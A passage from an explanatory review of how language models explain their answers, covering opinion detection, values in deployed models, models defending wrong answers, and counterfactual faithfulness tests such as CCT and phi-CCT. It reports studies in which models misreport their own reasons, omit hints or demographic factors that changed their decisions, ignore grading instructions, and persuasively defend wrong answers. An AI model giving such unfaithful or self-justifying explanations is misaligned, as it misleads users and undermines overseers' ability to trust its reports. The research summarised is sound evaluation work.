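RoBERTa misses most of the opinion, while GPT-4o-mini with a bare prompt wrongly flags nearly half of the objective sentences as opinion. Adding written rules and examples to the prompt helps a lot. But if 5% of sentences contained opinion, about two in three flags from the best system would still be wrong, so a person would have to check them. Newer models may well do better, but uncertain human labels limit how accurately anyone can measure the improvement.

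All of these tests used news text. Explanations contain less sarcasm and fewer calls for political action, such as arming Ukraine, and probably more mild praise. A detector that reads one sentence at a time will also struggle with value premises. "This policy protects bodily autonomy" looks like a factual statement, and it expresses an opinion only when the model uses it to settle a dispute.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists that highlights subjective sentences and reports the percentage of sentences that are subjective. Its classifier has an F1 of 0.78 in English. The highlighting would also be useful for explanations, but the percentage could mislead, because an explanation with nine factual sentences and one opinion would score 10% even if its conclusion depended entirely on the opinion.

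### When a model explains a grade

In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, GPT-4o-mini graded undergraduates' answers to statistics questions and explained its grades. Annotators read 50 explanations in each of four groups and counted those that favoured subjective factors, such as clarity or style, over the grading rubric.

| Dataset | Model's grade matched the human's | Model's grade differed |
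| --- | --- | --- |
| ISTUDIO | 13 of 50 (26%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| CLASSIFIES | 19 of 50 (38%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |

The simple 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 38 percentage points for ISTUDIO and 20 to 56 for CLASSIFIES, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, especially for CLASSIFIES. These explanations from GPT-4o-mini also went against the instruction in its prompt to put students' understanding ahead of how precisely they expressed it.

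However, the matched and mismatched samples are not directly comparable. The matched samples contained only answers that both the human and the model had graded as partially correct, whereas the mismatched samples could contain answers with any grade. For the mismatched answers, the annotators also had to say whose grade was better, so they knew the grades conflicted, which may have made them more critical. They preferred the human grade in 76% of the ISTUDIO cases and 90% of the CLASSIFIES cases, so most of the mismatches were probably model errors. The study gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

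The labels also overlap, which is a little odd. Of the 50 matched ISTUDIO explanations, 96% followed the rubric and 26% favoured subjective factors over it, so at least 11 must have received both labels.

If the ISTUDIO rates held in general, an explanation that appeals to clarity or style would be a weak sign that the model's grade differs from the human one. GPT-4o-mini's grades matched human grades about 80% of the time on that dataset. By Bayes' rule, a subjective explanation would raise the chance of a mismatch from about 20% to 31%. A teacher might reasonably recheck a grade with such an explanation, but most of these grades would still match.

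### Opinions and values in deployed models

Two AI companies have measured something similar in real conversations, with wildly different results.

OpenAI built a test of about 500 questions on 100 political topics, each asked from five political slants, and had its GPT-5 thinking model grade the responses. It then applied the same method to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. OpenAI attributes this low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but doesn't report how often they do. If 1 in 100 responses concerned politics, for instance, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias. OpenAI also gives no accuracy figure for the grader.

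*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. A model classed 44% of them as subjective, meaning that Claude's responses needed significant interpretation rather than relying mainly on facts. Human reviewers found this classification 94% accurate on a sample. Claude expressed at least one value in 98.6% of the subjective conversations.

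Huang and colleagues define a value broadly, as any normative consideration that appears to guide a response, whether or not Claude states it. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Few people would object to a clear answer, so a value in this sense can be uncontroversial or even go unnoticed.

| Work | What it counts | What qualifies | Result |
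| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT responses on any subject | Signs of political bias | Under 0.01% |
| Huang and colleagues | Conversations that a model classed as subjective | Any value, stated or implied | 98.6% |
| Kunz and Kuhlmann | Explanations in selected Alpaca answers | Two of three raters say subjective | 0.7% or 5.8% |
| *Concept-based Rubrics* | Explanations of grades | Subjective factors favoured over the rubric | 26% to 76% |

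These figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. A response may contain no explanation or several, and a conversation may include many responses, which gives it more chances to contain a value. Neither company reports the figure needed here, the share of explanations from deployed models that present a contested opinion as fact.

Users may also judge differently from a company's own grader. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. These users were judging political answers, where a slant can be noticeable even if it is rare across everything ChatGPT writes, so the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's tiny estimated rate.

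### Does preference training remove opinion?

If Kunz and Kuhlmann are right that GPT-4's training discouraged bias, subjective explanations may have been more common before preference training. This is plausible, but they had no earlier version of GPT-4 to test this on.

Preference training can strengthen or shift the views a model expresses rather than simply erase them. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that it made models express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) used questions from opinion surveys and found that some models trained on human feedback leaned to the left.

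That isn't quite what Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed, because a survey question asks for an opinion, unlike an instruction to fix a regular expression. A model could give firm answers about gun rights when asked and still have learned never to volunteer a view while explaining code. Both findings could be true of the same model, which I think is the most likely reading of the evidence.

Newer results suggest that the outcome depends on what developers reward. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models. Scores have not fallen steadily, since the worst-case score was 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted to use the evaluation for training as well as testing, so later models might improve partly by learning what this grader penalises. All of these models had gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't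 isolate its effect.

Hall and his co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance. This suggests that much of the visible slant depends on how the model has been told to write, though whatever produced the slant may still be present after the prompt is changed.

The conjecture that preference training made GPT-4's explanations less subjective is reasonable but untested. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask one model the same questions at three stages (base, after instruction fine-tuning and after preference training) and have raters count the opinions in its explanations without knowing which stage produced them. None of these studies did this.

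### Opinion in the choice of reasons

A model's response can favour one view without stating an opinion. Asymmetric coverage, in which a response stresses one legitimate view and plays down others, was one of the three most common kinds of bias in OpenAI's test. Every sentence in such a response can be accurate. Huang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which someone complains that their job doesn't match their role. A suggestion to reshape the role favours personal agency, while a suggestion to use the chance to learn new skills favours professional growth, though neither contains an opinion word.

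The clearest evidence comes from models that judge other models' answers. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Among the 19 judges that did not depend heavily on the order of the responses, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight found plan A more insightful.

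Cao and colleagues explain such splits by the weight that each judge gives to each attribute. They fitted the model

Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(*b* + **w** · **d**),

where **d** records which response has more of each attribute, **w** holds the judge's weights, *b* is a constant lean and σ turns the total into a probability. Take the workout plans, with −1 for specificity because B has more, +1 for insight because A has more, and *b* = 0. A judge with weights of 2 for specificity and 1 for insight gets a total of −1, and prefers A with a probability of only 27%. Swap the weights and the probability is 73%. (These weights are invented for illustration.)

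The first of these judges could explain its choice by writing "B is more specific". That is true, and even the judges who preferred A would agree. But the explanation leaves out the contested judgement that specificity matters more than insight, so a rater looking for subjective wording would find none. Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly warn that an explanation that omits biased factors can wrongly make a model appear unbiased.

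Differences in weight don't fully explain the judges' disagreements. The judges also agreed less on some very important attributes, such as factual accuracy, where agreement was 64.2% when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues studied choices, not written explanations, and they point out that the fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour rather than its internal computation. Their results therefore don't establish whether "B is more specific" truthfully reports why a judge chose B. One way to investigate this would be to give the judge pairs in which the more specific response is worse in other respects, and see whether the judge still chooses it.

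## Explanations that defend wrong answers

Some explanations fail on matters that nobody disputes, such as arithmetic. Kunz and Kuhlmann asked a model, which they don't name, for the result of 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54. It answered 0.8117. They asked it to explain, and it gave two steps:

| Step | Model's figure | Correct figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1/7 and 1/17 | 0.7117 | 0.2017 |
| Add 0.54 to that | 0.8117 | 0.7417 |

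The steps are inconsistent with each other, because 0.7117 + 0.54 is 1.2517. The two fractions would have to add up to 0.2717 to give 0.8117. Readers can see without a calculator that they can't add up to 0.7, since both are below 0.15. The explanation is laid out as a calculation, but its last line just repeats the answer the model had already given.

### How an early answer shapes the explanation

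Suppose a model answers a question before explaining it.

1. Working from the question alone, the model writes an answer, such as "Yes" or "0.8117".
2. The network now takes in the question and the answer together. In its training text, the words after an answer usually support it, so supporting words get high probabilities and "no, that's wrong" gets a low one.
3. Each supporting statement becomes part of the text, and later statements tend to fit it as well.

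None of these steps depends on the answer being right. The model can't delete the answer either, though it could still add a correction.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to give its answer before its reasoning. A pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, and GPT-4 had to find the price of the pen. It answered $1.25, which is half the total. It then set up the right equation and correctly found that the pencil costs $2.25, but wrote 2.25 − 2 = 1.25 instead of 0.25. A model that can solve the equation can normally do that subtraction, so the earlier answer probably caused the error.

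Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for the same thing on a larger scale. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They chose these because a transformer can't reliably work out the answer in the computation for a single token. Yet GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

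GPT-4 wrote, for instance, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (the product is actually 9685). When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. It rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made many of these claims to stay consistent with an earlier answer, not because they lacked the knowledge. I find this convincing for the prime numbers, where the check is easy. I trust the percentages less, because every claim in this second stage was false, so a model that tended to answer no would also have scored well.

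Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut their error rate to zero on questions about senators, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But in 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, the reasoning included a claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately. A mistake early in the reasoning can lead a model to make further false claims, just as committing to an answer early can.

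Reasoning first also helps less if the model already leans strongly towards an answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For most of these, they could predict the eventual answer fairly well from the network's internal values just before the reasoning began. They then pushed those values towards the wrong answer while the model wrote. In some of the resulting explanations, the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises, much as GPT-4 did with the pen. Stronger pushes often made the explanations incoherent. The push also acted on the words of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. It had little success with the one reasoning model they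 tried.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model could in principle correct a mistake partway through an explanation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how often this happens by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected a user's apparent claim that 1 + 1 is 3 and suggested counting blocks, but when the same claim appeared in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

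Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025.

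Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In five common instruction datasets, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%, which supports this explanation.

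However, planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. By contrast, GPT-4 caught 87% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the questions were hard to answer at once but produced claims that were easy to check one at a time. Models may lack the knowledge to correct many ordinary errors.

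### Why unfamiliar questions carry more risk

Language models often guess instead of admitting that they don't know, which can leave them with wrong answers to defend. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and grading reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

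McCoy and colleagues explain which guesses are likely to be wrong. A network that has learned to predict text tends to produce familiar text, so it is less accurate when the right answer is unfamiliar. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. On a simple cipher, it correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely. Kunz and Kuhlmann chose the sum 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54 because it is also unfamiliar.

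GPT-4's explanation for another cipher had little to do with its answer, even though the explanation came first. Each letter of the message had been moved ten places forward in the alphabet, so the first word, "Dryco", stood for "Those". GPT-4 decoded its five letters as A, i, m, w and e, of which only the last is right. It then gave the first word as "After", which doesn't match those letters. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, it said 1, as it did for all 15 of the wrong answers they asked about.

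OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, except on harder versions. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the 47% doesn't indicate how accurate a current model would be. Current models are probably still most likely to fail on the most unusual inputs, because they also start by learning to predict text, but new tests are needed to measure the remaining gap.

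### Models told to defend a wrong answer

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, gave models wrong answers and told them to "convince the audience" that each answer was "definitely correct". They use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right.

The experiments used the second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They also used 600 pairs of sentences in which the first either implied or contradicted the second, and had the models argue that it did neither. For the everyday questions, three online raters scored how convincing each answer was as 1, 3 or 5, both before and after the explanation.

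| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large. The "before" scores should be about the same in each row, because raters gave them without seeing an explanation, yet they differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any of the increases. Different groups of raters may have used the scale differently, and Ajwani and colleagues report poor agreement between raters. The study also didn't include an uninformative explanation for comparison, so some of the increase could come from seeing any text at all. A second-best answer also isn't always very wrong. For example, "trouble" was the "wrong" answer to a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

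The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasion strategies. These were the most common, with the range across the three models:

| Strategy | Everyday questions | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reframing the question | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Comparing the answer favourably with others | 79–90% | 20–37% |
| Selecting evidence | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Selecting facts | 67–72% | 37–56% |
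| Exaggerating confidence | 38–65% | 62–78% |

In one example of reframing, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second sentence is only that two boys are throwing pebbles into water, so the first clearly implies it. GPT-4's explanation for the label "neutral" was that the second sentence was not a comprehensive summary of the first. That is true, but the task was not to judge whether it was a good summary.

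Some of these strategies came from the instructions, which required certainty and an explanation of why the other options were wrong. The researchers didn't count the strategies in explanations of right answers, but they expect those explanations to contain them too. A confident tone or a selective list of facts is therefore poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

Experiments that instruct a model to defend an error show that it can do so, but not that it tends to. Neither Ajwani's explanations nor Tsui's planted errors measure how often models defend errors in ordinary use. In the sum example, the model made the mistake itself, but the user then asked for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues observed both the error and its defence without asking for either, although they picked questions that would provoke them. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that models sometimes defend errors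 unprompted, but they don't establish how often.

### Checking the steps and the claims

The simplest check is to recalculate. Typing `1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54` into Python gives about 0.7417, so the answer is wrong, and `0.7117 + 0.54` shows that the stated steps are wrong too. Checking only the steps can miss a mistake. Someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 from left to right does each addition and multiplication correctly, so only recalculating the original expression reveals the error.

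Running code applies the same idea to programs, and would have immediately exposed GPT-4's faulty search pattern for "milk". McCoy and colleagues suggest giving models a component that executes Python, so that the familiarity of an answer doesn't affect the calculation. This could prevent wrong answers as well as catch them, but the model would still have to write the correct program.

The second stage of Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a useful way to check factual claims. GPT-4 had said that a senator from New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, giving John P. Hale as the example. In a new conversation that didn't include this answer, the researchers asked whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 now said no, it was Bowdoin College. Leaving out the original answer matters because a checker that sees it may continue to defend it. Testing the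 method on true claims as well would show how often the model wrongly rejects them. If the model doesn't know the fact, the claim has to be checked against an outside source.

Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking for explanations of several rival answers to counter the selective use of facts. In the pebble example, an explanation for "implies" would include the fact that everything in the second sentence also appears in the first, which makes the argument about summaries look irrelevant. They didn't test this advice. It will help less when a model can argue equally well for every answer, though the reader still learns not to rely on those arguments.

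### False support as a sign of a wrong answer

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) found that faults in a model's explanation often reveal a wrong answer, which is especially useful when the answer is hard to check directly. They gave models short passages with questions, then judged whether each explanation agreed with the passage (factuality) and whether the answer followed from the explanation (consistency). An explanation can meet both criteria without being faithful to the model's own reasons.

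One test used synthetic passages containing facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", followed by a question such as who hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, answered before explaining, 95% of its explanations supported its answer but only 52% agreed with the passage. When it explained first, 65% supported its answer and 73% agreed with the passage. This is consistent with the idea that a model that answers first then writes an explanation to fit its answer. The pattern was less clear on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia text.

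Ye and Durrett report how often the answer was right (*A*), how often the explanation was factual (*F*) and how often the two matched (*M*), meaning a right answer with a factual explanation or a wrong answer with a false one. The share of cases with both a right answer and a factual explanation is then

(*A* + *F* + *M* − 1) / 2.

For InstructGPT answering first on the synthetic passages, this is (0.548 + 0.516 + 0.896 − 1) / 2 = 0.48. Dividing by *F* gives 93%, the share of answers with factual explanations that were right. The same calculation gives the other rows.

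| Model and questions | Order | Right overall | Right if explanation factual | Right if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Answer first | 55% | 93% | 14% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Explanation first | 58% | 67% | 35% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Answer first | 54% | 73% | 12% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explanation first | 62% | 76% | 6% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Answer first | 82% | 97% | 8% |
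| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Explanation first | 86% | 92% | 19% |

In almost every row, a false explanation was a strong sign that the answer was wrong. Factual explanations were a less reliable sign of a correct answer, since about a quarter of the HotpotQA answers that had them were wrong.

Ye and Durrett put this to use by going through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each synthetic question and taking the first with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. They could automate the check because a factual explanation had to match two sentences in the passage word for word.

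Explanations are harder to check against ordinary text, where they used the share of an explanation's words that also appear in the passage. They admit this is a weak signal. In one HotpotQA example, InstructGPT's explanation gave the manga *Seito Shokun!* 64 chapters. The passage lists 24 for that title and 64 for another, so almost all the words in the false explanation appear in the passage. Word overlap still helped somewhat. On pairs of sentences from *e-SNLI*, adjusting the model's predictions with 128 labelled examples raised accuracy from 59.4% to 65.4% using its probabilities alone, and to 68.5% with word overlap included.

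These models date from 2022 and had high error rates. A newer model that makes fewer obvious mistakes may also leave fewer obvious signs of the mistakes it does make.

### Which words a wrong explanation cites

A more recent approach uses a second, simpler model to identify which words in a text count as evidence. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 classify encyclopedia entries (WikiOntology), news stories (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB) and explain each choice. He also trained classifiers that score a label by adding up a contribution from each word or two-word phrase, positive if it supports the label and negative if it contradicts it. For each text, he took the strongest supporting and contradicting words or phrases, up to five of each, and counted how many DeepSeek-R1's explanation mentioned.

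| Dataset | Supporting words cited: right answers | Wrong answers | Contradicting words cited: right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

In all three datasets, explanations of wrong answers cited fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones than explanations of correct answers did. Patil measures this asymmetry by adding the two gaps, which gives 30 percentage points for WikiOntology (95% interval 20 to 41) and 13 for IMDB (12 to 15). For AG News, the total is about 16 points with the classifier used in the table and 27 with another.

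These numbers can be read in two ways because the paper is inconsistent about which label the words contradict. For example, DeepSeek-R1 might label a negative review positive because it contains the word "brilliant". That word contradicts the true label but supports the model's label. If Patil's contradicting words oppose the model's label, then explanations for wrong answers contain evidence against those answers, which would be surprising and useful. If they oppose the true label, the explanations are just citing the words that led to the wrong answer.

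The abstract describes the first reading. But the detailed method measures words against the simple classifier's prediction, which will usually be the true label if that classifier is accurate. The discussion also refers to the true label. One of Patil's checks also fits the second reading. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AG News stories was 87.7% after contradicting words were removed and 85.4% after random words were removed, as one would expect if the contradicting words had been misleading it.

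The method has other limits. It covers one model, and it matches words regardless of meaning, so it counts "despite the brilliant acting" as citing "brilliant" and misses paraphrases. It also needs a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same task. Anyone with such a classifier can compare its label directly with the language model's, and a disagreement would be a reason to check the answer before reading the explanation.

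## Explanations that misreport the model's own reasons

Checking the facts in an explanation can't show whether those facts produced the answer. The usual way to find out is a counterfactual test.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this approach well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They had models reason step by step before answering, and added "biasing features" to the input, such as a line suggesting a particular answer or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention a feature that had changed the answer.

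*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the design with an arithmetic problem. Asked whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) is 3 or 6, a model multiplies the numbers and correctly chooses 6. When the question also includes a suggestion that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. Readers of the second explanation would see an arithmetic mistake but no sign of the suggestion.

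Parcalabescu and Frank reran the test on 11 open models, with 100 examples per task. On sentence pairs from *e-SNLI*, the five chat models failed on 53% to 82% of the examples. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, passed every time, but only because it was insensitive to the added text. A model can therefore pass because the added text had no effect, in which case the result is not evidence about whether its explanation is accurate.

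Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, avoided this problem by counting only the questions where a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares marking the answer. They tested three small instruction-tuned models on three datasets. In every combination, at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint, and nearly all omitted it when it was a tag or squares. A language model labeled whether each explanation mentioned the hint, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 80% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

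Zaman and Srivastava don't think this proves the explanations unfaithful. A short text about a huge computation has to leave things out, so they argue that an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete. To test this, they sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference with the tags and squares.

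That 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation mentions the hint with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *k* = 16, a *p* of only 13% gives an 89% chance that at least one explanation mentions the hint. Users normally see one explanation, so in this case they would miss the hint about seven times in eight. Selectivity is also a weak excuse for omitting a hint that changes the answer, because the hint makes the difference, as the lightning does in Lombrozo's forest fire example.

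In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the written reasoning with three dots. Among the explanations that had failed the hint test, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. The written steps did affect those answers, but such steps can still mislead. In the example with 3!, the line "3! = 3" may well lead the model to choose 3, but the reader doesn't learn where that line came from.

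### Unstated influences in hiring, loans and admissions

Professors' hints and black squares are artificial influences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models did not mention when making decisions an organisation might delegate to them. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students, and gave their reasoning each time.

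One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and it didn't cite religion in either explanation. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the first application, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the second.

A single pair like this proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance. But chance should change decisions in both directions about equally often. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of roughly 90 applications. Without a real effect, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a million tries. When the decision changed, the explanations cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

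Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 of the inputs for each task and propose factors that might matter, so they didn't have to guess the influences in advance. Another step produced versions of each application with and without the factor. The researchers called an influence unstated if its effect was statistically significant and the explanations cited it in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

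By this standard, five of the seven models favoured female candidates in hiring. Across the three tasks, the effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those involving gender, race or religion favoured women or minority groups. The method also found influences that a hand-made list of demographic factors would have missed, such as two Gemma models' preference for formally written loan applications.

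These results suggest where to audit but do not establish discrimination. Some edits may have changed more than the intended factor, although the team discarded 42% of the proposed factors to limit this. Only 67% of the reported effects have a 95% interval that excludes zero, which is low given that the team selected them for being significant.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast seemed the most open of the seven models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of Grok's mentions were denials, such as noting a loan applicant's background as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts a denial as a mention. If the factor did affect the decision, though, the denial would mislead the reader more than silence would.

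### Changing a single word

A counterfactual test can change a text by just one adjective. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a description of an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters "the building", and asked whether it follows that the older man is outdoors. The model gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning the description leaves the question open, and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building.

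The researchers then changed "the building" to "the greyish building" and asked again in a new conversation. The model now gave 93.8% to "entailment", which means the man must be outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". Both versions included the sweeping, so it can't account for the change.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues devised the original version of this test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation contained any of them. In one example, a musician wears a black suit, and the model has to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer from neutral to contradiction, which makes sense because the suit is black. But the explanation, "A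 man is not a tall person," didn't mention the word "blue."

The score on the original test is

(answer-changing insertions that the explanation mentions) / (all answer-changing insertions).

Atanasova and colleagues tested small models that they had fine-tuned on human explanations. They searched for words that would change a model's answer when inserted into the text, then checked whether its explanation mentioned them. On *e-SNLI*, the explanations left out the decisive words in 41% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the words. On two sets of common-sense questions, the range was 67% to 88%. Because the researchers were looking for insertions that changed the answer, these figures don't estimate how often explanations fail in ordinary use, and a longer search would have found more failures. An inserted word might also work indirectly, by drawing the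 model towards another part of the text. They expected this to be rare but left it for later research.

### Why repeating the question earns full marks

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could get a perfect score on the original test by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Every inserted word would then appear in the explanation, but readers would learn nothing about which words had mattered.

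Something similar happened with ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Explanations from Meta's Llama 2 70B left out the decisive word in 24% of cases on ECQA, compared with 29% on *e-SNLI*, so the original test made the ECQA explanations look better. But those explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they often included the decisive word just because they included most of the words.

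A good explanation also has to leave out the words that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states the requirement as an "if and only if": the explanation should mention a change exactly when the change influenced the decision. Siegel and colleagues turned this into a score by measuring the correlation between two quantities. For each insertion *i*, let *Eᵢ* be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Iᵢ* be the size of the word's effect. The score is

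*r* = Σ(*Eᵢ* − *Ē*)(*Iᵢ* − *Ī*) / √[Σ(*Eᵢ* − *Ē*)² · Σ(*Iᵢ* − *Ī*)²],

where *Ē* and *Ī* are the averages. They called this the correlational counterfactual test, or CCT. It gives 0 if the explanations mention influential words no more readily than other words, and higher values if they do.

The effect *I* is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the insertion:

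*I* = ½ Σ |*P*(answer) − *Q*(answer)|.

For "greyish", the probability of entailment rose from 0.2% to 93.8%, and that of neutral fell from 99.8% to 6.1%. The distance is therefore ½(0.936 + 0.937), or about 0.94 out of a possible 1. This measure catches large shifts that leave the top answer unchanged. The original test counts a change when a word raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not when it raises it from 1% to 49%.

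On this measure, Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 on e-SNLI but only 0.08 on ECQA. The words its ECQA explanations mentioned were only weakly related to the words that had mattered to its answers.

### The phi-CCT, with a worked case

Many companies don't release their models' probabilities. In their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues therefore simplified the test by recording only whether the answer changed. This version, the phi-CCT, needs four counts:

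| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word changed the answer | *a* | *b* |
| Word didn't change the answer | *c* | *d* |

The score is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no quantities:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

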